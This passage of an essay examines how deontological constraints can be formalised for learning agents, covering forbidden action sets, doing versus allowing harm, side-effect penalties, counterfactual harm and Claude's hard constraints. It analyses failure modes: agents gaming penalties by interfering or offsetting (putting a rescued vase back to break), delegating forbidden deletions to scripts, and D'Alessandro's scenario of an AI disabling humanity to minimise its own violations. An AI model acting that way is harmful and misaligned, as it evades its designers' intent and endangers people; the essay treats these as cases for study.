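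Penalties don't solve the problem either. If each killing carries a penalty of $M$ no matter who commits it, killing one person to prevent five killings incurs $M$ and refraining incurs $5M$, so killing has the lower penalty however large $M$ is. *On Defending Deontology* (McNaughton and Rawling, 1998) calls the general version of this problem the "consequentialist vacuum cleaner". A consequentialist can accept any value a deontologist points to and then maximise it. For example, if disrespecting people is terrible, the consequentialist concludes that you should disrespect one person to stop someone else from disrespecting two.

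Now forbid the action instead:

$$C = \{(s, \text{kill}) : s \in S\}.$$

This rules out killing and leaves refraining, as the deontologist wanted. The simplest agent-relative norm can therefore be expressed as a forbidden set, and it belongs in the first row of the scale with "keep off the lawn". The model only has to include killing as an action, or at least include where the gun is pointing when someone pulls the trigger.

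The action in a state-action pair always belongs to the agent whose choices the model describes, while the Mafia's killings enter the model only through the states that follow. A set of forbidden actions therefore includes the reference back to the agent that McNaughton and Rawling's brackets make explicit. A set of forbidden states does not, unless the modeller records in the state who did the killing. For example, "the agent has killed someone" is true after you kill the sixth stranger and false after the Mafia kill the five.

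### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

The logician John Horty distinguishes what ought to be from what an agent ought to do. McNaughton and Rawling take an example from Donald Regan that shows how the two can differ. You can choose between an act with an even chance of producing ten units of good or none and an act that is certain to produce nine. In the best possible world, you gamble and get ten. If what ought to be is whatever happens in that world, it ought to be that you gamble. But you ought to take the nine, because the gamble produces only five on average.

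Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, impose norms about what an agent ought to do on a learning agent. The basic formula of their logic reads "agent $\alpha$ ought to see to it that $\varphi$". It is true when the agent's optimal action ensures $\varphi$, regardless of chance and what other agents do. An action is optimal when no alternative has a higher expected value. The condition $\varphi$ can include probabilities. One example in the paper is that, with probability at least 0.5, the agent eventually reaches a goal while avoiding a pit.

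The reward describes only the agent's mission. In Makarova and Abbas's example, a home care robot should remind someone to take medication, help with the shower and make breakfast, all as quickly as possible. Social expectations conflict with the quickest order. On most days breakfast follows the shower, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas argue that a reward balancing all this would be hard to design, so they state such norms as formulas. Their algorithm then improves the robot's policy step by step while keeping it among the policies that satisfy the formula. They prove that it converges to a local optimum, so a better compliant policy may exist.

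This keeps the norm apart from the reward, as a forbidden set does, and a formula can also govern how events unfold over time. But somebody has to write the formula, since the robot doesn't infer it from watching people. The phrase "ought to see to it that" also doesn't make a norm agent-relative. One of Hammerton's rules, that each agent must ensure that no one is disloyal to the Supreme Leader, applies to every agent but gives them all the same aim. In the Mafia case, the norm is agent-relative if $\varphi$ is "the agent does not kill", but not if $\varphi$ is "there are as few killings as possible". Makarova and Abbas treat all other agents as part of the environment's uncertainty, so the labels on the states would have to record who committed each killing.

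Their logic also derives an agent's duties from maximising a second, implicit value function. Many deontologists would accept the resulting constraint on the robot but reject this account of its source. McNaughton and Rawling, following W. D. Ross, hold that what is right is at least partly independent of what is good.

### The charge of paradox

If killing is so bad, it seems odd to forbid one killing that would prevent five others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* attributes this apparent paradox to the assumptions that acts are wrong because their typical consequences are bad and that badness adds up across people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick rejected this picture and contrasted side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would minimise the total number of violations. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia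 (Robert Nozick)* gives the example of a mob that will violate many rights unless it is calmed by the punishment of someone known to be innocent, which a utilitarianism of rights would recommend but a side constraint would forbid.

Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. When I accept a painful operation to avoid worse pain later, I am the one who benefits. When I kill one stranger to save five, the stranger gets nothing in return, and there is no larger social being that benefits from the trade. Nozick thinks people are inviolable, which they would not be if anyone were allowed to kill them whenever that would prevent enough other killings.

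The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument as suggestive but incomplete. A utilitarian doesn't have to believe in a social being, only that it is rational to reduce burdens, whoever bears them. And even if burdens don't add up across lives, showing that it is forbidden to impose them on someone takes a further argument. Nozick also left open whether rights give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". McNaughton and Rawling treat the prohibition as basic. They argue that every moral theory has basic principles, such as the consequentialist's claim that only value matters. That seems a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, though it gives someone who doesn't share the intuition little reason to adopt it.

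There is also a logical version of the problem, due to Mark Schroeder. Hans, Franz and Jens can each kill someone, and each could thereby prevent the other two from killing. Write $H$ for the outcome in which only Hans kills, $J\&F$ for the one in which Jens and Franz both do, and so on. Suppose we try to capture the constraint with a single ranking of outcomes for everyone. Hans must not kill, so $J\&F$ must rank above $H$. Jens must not kill either, so $H\&F$ must rank above $J$. Since two killings are worse than one, we also have $J$ above $J\&F$ and $H$ above $H\&F$. Together these give

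$$J \succ J\&F \succ H \succ H\&F \succ J,$$

which is a circle. The usual remedy is to consequentialize by giving each agent a separate ranking.

*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* proposes to keep the single ranking and divide the outcomes more finely. People can think of themselves without realising it. In one of the paper's examples, you are queueing for a prize and decide that the woman in the next queue should have it, then discover you were looking at yourself in a mirror. "She gets the prize" and "I get the prize" describe the same event, but you evaluated them differently. Philosophers call first-personal thought *de se*, Latin for "of oneself".

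On this account, only Hans can consider the outcome "I kill" as he thinks it. Jens can consider only "Hans kills". The ranking can therefore put every "I kill" outcome at the bottom, below any outcome in which two other people kill, without becoming circular, because Hans's "I kill" is never among Jens's options. The paper shows that such a ranking is consistent but leaves its justification open.

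A forbidden set of actions avoids the circle even more simply, because it doesn't rank anything. Hans, Franz and Jens can all comply with the ban on "kill" at the same time. But a learner that watches videos gets its evidence in the third person. It sees that Hans walked away, and must store this as something *the agent* did before it can apply the rule to Jens or itself.

### One violation now or several later

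The Mafia case compares your killing with killings by other people, whereas Hammerton describes a conflict that involves only one person's conduct. Sita has made a promise to Chang that is due today, and promises to Ash and Bart that are due tomorrow. If she keeps her promise to Chang, she will be unable to keep the other two, so she must break either one promise today or two tomorrow.

Two agent-relative rules disagree about what she should do. If she must, at each moment, not break a promise at that moment, she has to keep her word to Chang. If she must minimise her own promise-breaking overall, she has to break it. Hammerton calls the rule about each moment *moment-relative* and the rule about the total *moment-neutral*. In symbols, a time variable $t$ plays the part that $x$ played before:

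$$\forall x\,\forall t\ \big(x \text{ must at } t \text{ act such that } [\,x \text{ does not break a promise at } t\,]\big).$$

The moment-neutral rule has no $t$ inside its brackets. A state-action pair describes what the agent does *now*, so a plain ban on breaking promises is moment-relative as well as agent-relative.

Suppose Sita has five promises due tomorrow instead of two, which makes this a one-for-five case with the same person on both sides. The plain ban requires her to keep her promise to Chang today and leaves her with no permitted action tomorrow. Scobee and Sastry's recursion would then forbid keeping the promise to Chang too, so she would have no permitted action today either, and the ban would extend back to the day she made too many promises. The only guidance she gets from the hard constraint is not to overpromise, which would have been good advice then but doesn't help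 her now.

A budget constraint can settle her choice. If each broken promise counts as one, with no discounting, breaking the promise to Chang gives a total of one and keeping it gives a total of five. Any cap of at least one but less than five therefore requires her to break the promise to Chang. This minimises her violations, which a believer in the moment-relative rule says she may not do. A cap of five or more allows both options, and a cap below one allows neither.

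Discounting also makes the result depend on the length of a step, which has no moral importance. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, five violations that lie $k$ steps ahead count as $5 \times 0.9^k$, which drops below one at $k = 16$. A tight budget therefore requires Sita to break her promise today if the model divides the day into a few long steps, but a tight enough budget requires her to keep it if there are sixteen or more.

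A forbidden set could also express the moment-neutral rule by forbidding the agent to keep Chang's promise in exactly those states where keeping it would lead to more broken promises later. The learner would need to know what each choice makes impossible afterwards, so this rule belongs in the causal-model row of the scale.

Deciding which rule is correct is a task for moral philosophy, and Hammerton thinks it is an awkward one for deontologists. He argues that, depending on the form of their constraints, their theory is a version of agent-relative consequentialism, fails to single out an action where common sense does, or relies on an implausible principle against adding up violations. Sita's budget resembles agent-relative consequentialism, and her empty menu is an extreme case of failing to single out an action.

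### Acting through others

A ban on the agent's own killings does not cover paying someone else to kill. McNaughton and Rawling word the constraint more broadly, so that I should not "do or sanction" such killings. Sanctioning a killing is much harder to record than committing one. Suppose a woman transfers $10,000 to a stranger, either for a used car or for a murder. If the state contains only her bank balance and the action is the transfer, the record is the same in both cases.

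Forbidding any action that leads to someone killing an innocent person does not solve the problem. In the Mafia case, refraining leads to five such killings, so the ban covers both of your options and has the same flaw as a forbidden state. The woman who hires a killer differs from the person who refuses the Mafia because the killer acts on her instructions, while the Mafia act on their own. To capture this difference, the record has to include what she asked for, what the killer understood, and what he would do as a result. That requires history and a causal model, and some of the information may exist only in a conversation that nobody recorded.

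A software agent that is forbidden to delete a customer's files could also delegate the deletion, by writing a script that runs overnight or by asking another program to do it. A designer can count whatever the agent's own scripts do as the agent's act. Counting the other program's actions this way is less convincing if it is a separate system with its own instructions, because it might reject the request or carry it out in an unexpected way.

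Handing an act from a person to a machine raises a different problem. Suppose pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley is wrong partly because a responsible person is using him that way. If a robot is not a responsible agent, that part of the wrong is missing when the robot pushes him. Yet it would be very odd if people could make the push permissible by leaving it to a robot. One way to avoid this result is to forbid the robot to push because the man has a claim against being pushed, whoever does it, and to judge the decision to put the robot on the bridge as a separate human act.

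### Whose child?

Some agent-relative norms, such as "care for your own child", refer to the agent twice, first as the one who acts and again to help determine whom the duty concerns. In McNaughton and Rawling's example of a special duty, Lee has a reason to look after Alex because Alex is her child, and nobody who isn't Alex's parent shares that reason. Similar duties hold between friends, between debtors and lenders, and between people who make promises and those they make them to. McNaughton and Rawling point out that constraints such as the ban on killing differ because they protect everyone, whether or not the agent has any relationship with them. "Do not kill" therefore refers to the agent only as the one who acts.

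This creates a problem when a learner applies what it has learned to someone new. Suppose it watches Alice at a swimming pool. Her son Carl and Bob's daughter Dana sometimes get into difficulty at the same moment, and Alice always goes to Carl. The learner might infer "help Carl" or "help your own child". As long as the agent is Alice, the two norms forbid exactly the same actions in every state. Both therefore fit every demonstration, and both leave the same routes available, so the normalising sum $Z$ from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood is also the same:

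$$\frac{P(\mathcal{D}_{\text{Alice}} \mid C_{\text{own child}})}{P(\mathcal{D}_{\text{Alice}} \mid C_{\text{Carl}})} = 1.$$

The ratio stays at one whether there are ten recordings or ten thousand. If the learner then gives Bob the "help Carl" norm, Bob has to leave his own daughter in trouble. General knowledge about families might lead the learner to prefer "help your own child", but that preference would not come from watching Alice.

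Recordings of Bob would help, as long as the state records who is acting and who is whose parent. Once Bob goes to Dana while Carl also needs help, the norm "help Carl" has a likelihood of zero. The recordings would still fit an agent-neutral norm that as many children as possible should get help from their own parents. To rule that out, the learner needs a case in which Alice could leave Carl so that two other parents can reach their children.

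| Candidate norm | Alice, with Carl and Dana in trouble | Bob, with Carl and Dana in trouble | Alice, if leaving Carl lets two other parents reach their children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Carl | Carl | Carl | Stays with Carl |
| Help your own child | Carl | Dana | Stays with Carl |
| Maximise the number of children whose own parents help them | Carl | Dana | Leaves Carl |

The situation in the last column is rare, and more recordings of ordinary afternoons at the pool would not replace examples of it. Even with all three columns filled in, the learner might not know whether "own" includes a stepchild or a child someone is babysitting, unless the demonstrators include step-parents and babysitters.

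If a robot learns the norm "help your own child" from Alice's behaviour, the norm, taken literally, requires nothing of the robot, because it has no child. Its designer might want it to help Alice's child, the child of whichever family owns it, or whichever child is in most danger. Alice's behaviour can't settle which child the robot should help, because that depends on the robot's role rather than hers.

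### Hard constraints in Claude's constitution

The AI company Anthropic has written down some agent-relative constraints instead of having a system infer them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its AI model Claude. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), calls the document a crucial part of the training process. The constitution mostly favours judgement over rules, but it also lists a few hard constraints, which are things Claude should never do. Claude is meant to weigh other considerations against one another, but the hard constraints apply even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires breaking them.

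The constraints restrict Claude's own actions and are not goals for it to promote. A constraint of this form on biological weapons forbids Claude to help build them but does not require it to stop others from doing so. It therefore works as a side constraint, and Claude may not assist one attack even to prevent five.

Claude can also satisfy every hard constraint at once by refusing. Refusal is always available and never in the forbidden set, so Claude always has a permitted option and the recursive ban never starts. But no constraint of this kind can express a duty to act, because that would require forbidding refusal. Whatever Claude should do for people beyond refusing to harm them has to come from the rest of the document.

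Unlike a forbidden set, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also gives reasons. Askell and colleagues worry about how unexplained rules generalise. A model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Scobee and Sastry's construction removes options from the agent, whereas Claude keeps all its options and has to recognise when a request falls under a constraint. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the text. They also expect to revise the text, though the version on Anthropic's website in late November 2026 still opens in nearly the same words as the January version.

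## Doing harm and allowing it

A ban on killing works as a ban on an action only if the model can identify which actions are killings, which is often easy. Suppose a boulder rests at the top of a hill, Victor lies trapped at the bottom, and Bob can push the boulder or do nothing. In a second case, the boulder is already rolling toward Victor, and Bob can block it with his cart or do nothing. Victor dies if Bob pushes the boulder in the first case or does nothing in the second. Under common-sense morality, pushing the boulder does harm while standing by allows it, and pushing requires a much stronger justification.

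A learner that forbids the state "Victor is dead" loses this difference. On the first hill its ban rules out the push. On the second it rules out doing nothing, so Bob must block the boulder whatever that costs him. As in the Mafia case, the learner does better to forbid the action:

$$C = \{(s, \text{push}) : \text{someone lies below the boulder in } s\}.$$

This set bans the push and permits the null action everywhere, so the norm belongs in the first row of the scale, with "keep off the lawn". (Claude's hard constraints have the same form, with refusal as the null action.)

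Putting every harmful movement in the forbidden set and always leaving the null action out does not separate doing harm from allowing it, because a person can move and still only allow harm, or do harm by keeping still.

### Three accounts of the distinction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the main attempts to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. On Philippa Foot's account, an agent can *initiate* the sequence of events that ends in the harm, *sustain* it when it would otherwise have stopped, *enable* it by removing a barrier, or *forbear to prevent* it. Initiating and sustaining are ways of doing harm, while enabling and forbearing are ways of allowing it. Foot did not equate doing with movement. For example, an actor who stays at home on opening night spoils the play and does not merely allow it to be spoiled.

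Warren Quinn looked instead at the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. The agent does harm if that contribution is an action and allows harm if it is a failure to act. He made an exception for some objects that act on a person's behalf, such as a train.

Fiona Woollard builds on Foot's sequences by asking whether the fact about the agent is part of the sequence leading to harm or only a condition for it. If a boulder kills Victor, Bob's pushing it is part of the sequence, while his failure to block it is normally only a condition. But the absence of a barrier can be part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim, so the definition of doing harm depends partly on property. A review of her book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), objects that the account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm.

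All three philosophers think the distinction matters because of rights. Doing harm violates a negative right, a right against interference, while allowing harm violates at most a positive right to help. Quinn argued that negative rights must be stronger if people's bodies are to belong to them. If others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this doesn't explain why negative rights in particular deserve priority, since a morality could also give special protection to the upper half of the body. Woollard answers that ownership needs two kinds of protection. A constraint against doing harm forbids other people to damage what is mine, and a permission to allow harm means they can't demand it whenever they need it.

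### Bennett's objection

Woollard (2024) points out in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* that we can't judge whether the distinction matters until we know what it is. Jonathan Bennett thought that a clear definition would show that it doesn't matter. On his account, you do harm if most of the ways you could have behaved would not have led to it, and you allow harm if most of them would have. Pouring salt on a slug counts as killing it, because nearly anything else you could have done would have spared it. Leaving the slug in the path of a car counts as letting it die, because nearly anything else you could have done would also have left it there. The number of alternatives seems to have no moral importance in itself. Bennett thought that killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid, and that the difference disappears when the two are equally hard to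 avoid.

If a programmer applies Bennett's test by counting actions, the result depends on how the model divides them up. Suppose Bob, watching the boulder roll, can stand still, walk away or block it. Two of his three options lead to Victor's death, so standing still counts as allowing it. If the modeller replaces "block it" with "use the cart", "use a log" and "pull Victor clear", only two of the five options lead to the death, so standing still counts as doing harm.

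Quinn gives a more direct counterexample to Bennett's count. If Henry keeps perfectly still, dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill, but any movement would prevent this. On Bennett's count, Henry kills Bill by keeping still. In a second version, any movement sets off the bomb, and if Henry waves an arm, he merely allows Bill's death on Bennett's count. Both results seem backwards. Bennett replied that people assume stillness is harmless because it so rarely leads to anything interesting. He described someone who sits on another person's chest and suffocates her simply by not moving, which does look like killing.

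Howard-Snyder's example is harder for Bennett to explain. An assassin shoots Victor while a second assassin stands ready to shoot if the first hesitates. Almost anything the first could have done would have ended in Victor's death, so by Bennett's account the first assassin only allowed the death, even though he fired the bullet.

These cases suggest that Bennett's count is not the distinction people draw, so even if his count has no moral importance, their distinction may still have some. James Rachels attacked the distinction without defining it. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under water and leaves him there. Smith seems no worse than Jones. Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how strong a justification an act needs. Killing needs a far stronger justification than failing to rescue, but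 an unjustified failure to rescue can be as bad as an unjustified killing. That reply is enough for a constraint learner, since a forbidden set doesn't represent degrees of wrongness anyway.

### Switching off a ventilator

A patient will die without the ventilator he is using. Five new patients arrive who will die unless they can share it, and a doctor switches it off so that she can treat them. In a second case, an intruder related to the five sneaks in and switches the machine off with the same movement and for the same reason. If the model includes only the patients, the machine and the hand on the switch, the two cases have the same state and the same action.

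Jeff McMahan's account distinguishes the doctor from the intruder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm if they provided the protection and it either needs their continuing support or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise they do harm. He also allows the provider to be a team. The doctor belongs to the team that provided the ventilator, and the ventilator needs the hospital's power and staff, so she allows the patient to die. The intruder provided nothing, so he kills the patient. If saving five people can justify allowing one death but not killing, the doctor's act is permissible and the intruder's is not, which makes the two cases a matched pair.

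The verdict depends on who provided the protection. That is a fact about history, so the norm belongs in the second row of the scale. A variable for "the agent's team provided this machine" would separate the two cases. Hospital records would usually be enough to set that variable, though they might not settle whether a doctor who resigned that morning still belongs to the team.

Someone who removes protection they provided may still be doing harm rather than allowing it. On McMahan's account, a hangman who owns the trapdoor of his gallows might merely be withdrawing his support from the man standing on it. Samuel Rickless explains that this is a killing because nothing threatened the man until the hangman pulled the lever. So the record may also have to show whether a threat was already under way, which takes some knowledge of cause and effect.

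Philosophers disagree about how to classify removing the ventilator. Quinn and Bennett treat every removal of a barrier as doing harm. Rickless treats removing a barrier to an existing threat as allowing harm, even when a passer-by moves a safety net from under one person to catch five. On either view, the doctor and the intruder both do harm or both allow it, so any moral difference between them must come from something else, such as trespass. Matthew Hanser and Timothy Hall put such cases in a third category, but both think the moral status of these cases depends on who has a right to the resource, so for them, too, it can matter whose ventilator it is.

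### Harm through inaction

A car is rolling downhill towards a man in the road. The woman at the wheel can brake, but the car will then skid into a wall and break her legs. She does nothing. In one version she drove the car there, and in the other she is a passer-by who jumped in when she saw an empty car start to roll.

If she drove it there, she runs the man over. Foot likewise described the driver of a runaway trolley as choosing between killing one person and killing five, even though he would kill the five by not steering away. The passer-by only fails to save the man, and many people would think she may refuse to give up her legs for him. The recorded state and the null action are the same in both versions. The versions differ in who started the sequence, which is again a matter of history. A set that always permits the null action therefore wrongly permits the driver to do nothing.

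In an example from Nathan Hanna, an agent put poison in a teapot this morning and can now either warn the one person who is about to drink from it or save five people from drowning. It seems that she must give the warning, whereas a stranger who knew about the poison should save the five. But if five people were about to drink the tea and she could reach them only by driving over an unconscious man on a narrow road, she would not be allowed to do it. Letting one's own earlier act kill someone therefore seems worse than letting someone die but not as bad as killing. A forbidden set can give all these verdicts if the state records who poisoned the tea, but labeling each act only as "doing" or "allowing" would not be enough.

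Classifying Quinn's train case as killing or letting die requires even more information. You are travelling by train to save some drowning people when you see someone lying on the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run on so that you will arrive in time. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, because the train's movement serves your purpose. If you had left the brake alone for some other reason and would not have minded someone else pulling it, you would only have let the person die.

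Suppose two passengers, on separate trains like this one, are each pressing on a fellow passenger's wound. One leaves the brake alone because she wants the train to reach the river. The other leaves it alone because she can't let go of the wound, and she would be glad if someone else pulled the brake. On Quinn's account, the first kills and the second does not, even if their histories and surroundings are identical. This version of the distinction therefore belongs in the last row of the scale, with the borrowed library book.

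### Side-effect penalties and their baselines

AI researchers face a related problem when they want an agent to avoid damage that nobody thought to forbid. A robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, but its designers can't list every vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty from the reward:

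$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is a *baseline* state, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

- The *starting-state* baseline is the state in which the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the state that the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.
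- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

Only the two inaction baselines approximate the distinction between doing and allowing, because they leave out changes that would have happened without the agent. The starting-state baseline counts every change against the agent, including changes the agent did not cause.

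Krakovna and colleagues test the baselines with two conveyor belts. On one, a dish of sushi is moving towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal nearby. On the way, the agent can leave the dish alone or take it off the belt without losing time. On the other belt, a vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, and the agent earns 50 for removing it.

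For a simplified penalty, let $d$ be 1 when the dish or vase is intact in only one of the actual state and the baseline, and 0 otherwise. Let $\beta$ be 2. The customer eats the sushi at step 5, and the agent reaches its goal at step 8. With the starting-state baseline, an agent that leaves the dish alone is penalized 2 at each of the four steps from 5 to 8 and ends with 42. An agent that takes the sushi away from the customer ends with 50. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*.

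If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks at step 5 of 20. Under the inaction baseline, an agent that saves the vase loses 2 points at each of the 16 steps from 5 to 20, because the vase is intact when inaction would have left it broken. It ends with 18 points. An agent can reduce this penalty by *offsetting*, which here means collecting its reward and then putting the vase back so that it breaks at step 8. It is then penalized for only three steps and ends with 44 points.

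An agent that puts a vase on a belt does no damage until several steps later, so Krakovna and colleagues supplement the stepwise baseline by comparing the futures that would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. In the simplified version, each action that changes what will eventually happen to the dish or vase receives a one-time penalty of 2.

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi | Takes the sushi | Saves the vase | Saves the vase, then lets it break |
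|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 42 | 50 | 50 | 24 |
| Inaction | 50 | 42 | 18 | 44 |
| Stepwise inaction | 50 | 48 | 48 | 46 |

Only the stepwise baseline favours the right behaviour on both belts. Krakovna and colleagues found much the same in small grid worlds with more refined measures of $d$. One of these, relative reachability, measures how much harder each state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, averaged over all states. With this measure, the starting-state baseline led the agent to take the sushi, and most versions with the inaction baseline led it to put the vase back. The exception was a version that penalised only irreversible losses, so removing the vase incurred no penalty and left nothing to offset. The stepwise baseline avoided both errors.

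In a deterministic environment with known dynamics, the stepwise penalty depends only on the state and the action, so a designer could replace it by forbidding every action that makes things turn out worse than doing nothing would. The designer would have to work out the forbidden set again for each new environment, which puts it in the causal-model row. The set would never contain the null action, so it would let the driver run the man over by doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar weakness. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will soon crash, so a driving agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define for tasks in general.

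The poisoned teapot example shows another problem with the stepwise baseline. This baseline penalizes the agent for poisoning the tea, but from then on "doing nothing" means keeping quiet while someone drinks it. In the simplified version, a warning would add another 2 to the agent's penalty. The inaction baseline compares the present with a world where the agent never touched the teapot, so a warning ends the penalty and the agent has a reason to give one. Undoing one's own harm and breaking a rescued vase both return the world to the inaction baseline, so a penalty that discourages breaking the vase can also discourage undoing the harm.

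### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by asking how much better off someone would have been if the agent had taken a default action $\bar a$. If the agent does $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

$Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have had in the same case, and $U$ is the utility of the person affected. The maximum ensures that only losses count.

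In the main example, half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent through an allergic reaction. Under both treatments, 80 percent of patients survive. If the default is no treatment and survival is worth one, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies after treatment but would have lived without it. This is zero for treatment 1 and $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ for treatment 2, if the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered without treatment.

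An ordinary decision process doesn't contain enough information to calculate harm. It gives the probability of survival for each action, here 50, 80 and 80 percent. These figures fit a population in which all the allergic patients would have died anyway, so that treatment 2 harms nobody, but they also fit one in which all the allergic patients would have recovered anyway, so that it harms 20 percent. Survival rates aren't enough to tell these populations apart, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

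A *structural causal model* would supply the missing information. It specifies each patient's hidden traits and a function from those traits and the treatment to the outcome, so one can hold the patient fixed and change the treatment. The causal-model row of the scale therefore covers rules with two different requirements. The rule about the back gate requires only the effects of each action, while a rule against harming patients may also require what would have happened to the same patient otherwise. When nobody has such a model, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on the harm. For treatment 2, the bound is 20 percent, the smaller of the share who die if treated and the share who survive if untreated.

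A learner could avoid treatment 2 by imitating doctors, without calculating harm, but Richens and colleagues prove that this kind of shortcut can't work everywhere. They call an objective factual if it scores only actions, circumstances and actual outcomes. As long as the person's utility depends enough on outcomes, every factual objective recommends needless harm in some shifted environment, meaning that another action would do the person at least as much good with less harm. The proof constructs environments that have identical statistics but differ in which actions are more harmful. Since the objective gives the same scores in each, it must recommend needless harm in at least one. A fixed ban on one of two treatments has the same weakness. The theorem doesn't show how often such shifts occur, and a ban on treatment 2 may work well for years in the hospital where the learner learned it.

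The formula also does not specify what the default should be. If Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, she has failed to benefit him, because by default she keeps them. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him. A passing stranger who leaves a patient untreated does no harm by this measure, but a doctor whose guidelines require treatment does. In such cases, somebody has to know what the agent owes to whom before using the formula to determine whether there was harm.

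Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if doing it rather than some alternative caused a worse outcome instead of a better one. The harm is *strict* if the alternative would not have turned out even worse. Their examples show that whether an act counts as harm depends heavily on the modeller's choices. Refusing to give away golf clubs and refusing to tip a waiter have the same causal structure, but in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, only the second seems harmful.

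In another example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, to avoid a worse crash with a stationary car. If the self-driving car's only other option was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. If it could also have alerted Bob, and he would then have steered clear, it strictly harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction does no harm if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the treatment should be compared with no treatment. They also describe an officer who leaves a soldier to drown in a river watched by two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way,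 yet under Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed him. Both definitions still require moral judgement to set the default.

### Whether harm aversion makes an AI safe

Richens and colleagues build harm aversion into an agent by subtracting $\lambda$ times the expected harm from the expected utility. In their example, Treatment 2 saves 40 percent of all patients and kills 10 percent who would have lived without it. At $\lambda = 3$ its value is $0.8 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, the same as no treatment, even though it saves four people for each one it kills. Many deontologists accept a *harm-benefit asymmetry* of this kind, in which reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting. D’Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI guided by such a principle need not be safe.

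One of his arguments concerns having children. Creating a person causes all of that person's pains and pleasures. If harm is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and the pleasures of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its pains, then it is wrong to create people. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill's *paralysis argument* extends this kind of reasoning to everyday actions. Even a trip to the shops slightly changes when some children are conceived, and therefore who will exist, so it helps to cause everything those people suffer and enjoy. If doing harm is much worse than allowing it, the safest course is to do almost nothing. The trip is just as likely to cause unforeseen benefits, but according to *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025), Mogensen and MacAskill answer that doing good has no matching special weight.

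An AI convinced by these arguments might just switch itself off. D'Alessandro also grants that, if its norms are agent-relative, it presumably wouldn't kill people to stop them from having children. The danger arises if it tries to minimise its own violations over time. If it expects people to use it to create $10^{23}$ or more digital minds, it might decide to kill or disable the roughly $10^{10}$ people alive now so as not to help. Sita faced the same kind of choice, between breaking one promise today and several tomorrow. A moment-relative ban on killing would forbid the AI to act this way, but D'Alessandro notes that several philosophers defend the minimising view.

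An absolute ban on dangerous acts is hard to add because nearly every act has some chance of causing serious harm. A ban on all such acts would leave the AI almost nothing it could do. A ban on acts above some level of risk would give it no reason to prefer a thousand deaths to human extinction if both options were over the limit.

The paralysis argument has a good reply, which D'Alessandro accepts. Charlotte Unruh argues that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the act, judged beforehand, raises someone's risk of harm, and a trip to the shops usually doesn't. D'Alessandro concludes only that many ways of giving an AI moral principles carry risks, not that all do. He adds that most people who found that their moral theory recommended extinction would take this as strong evidence against the theory, but that nobody can count on an AI to do the same.

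## Intending harm and foreseeing it

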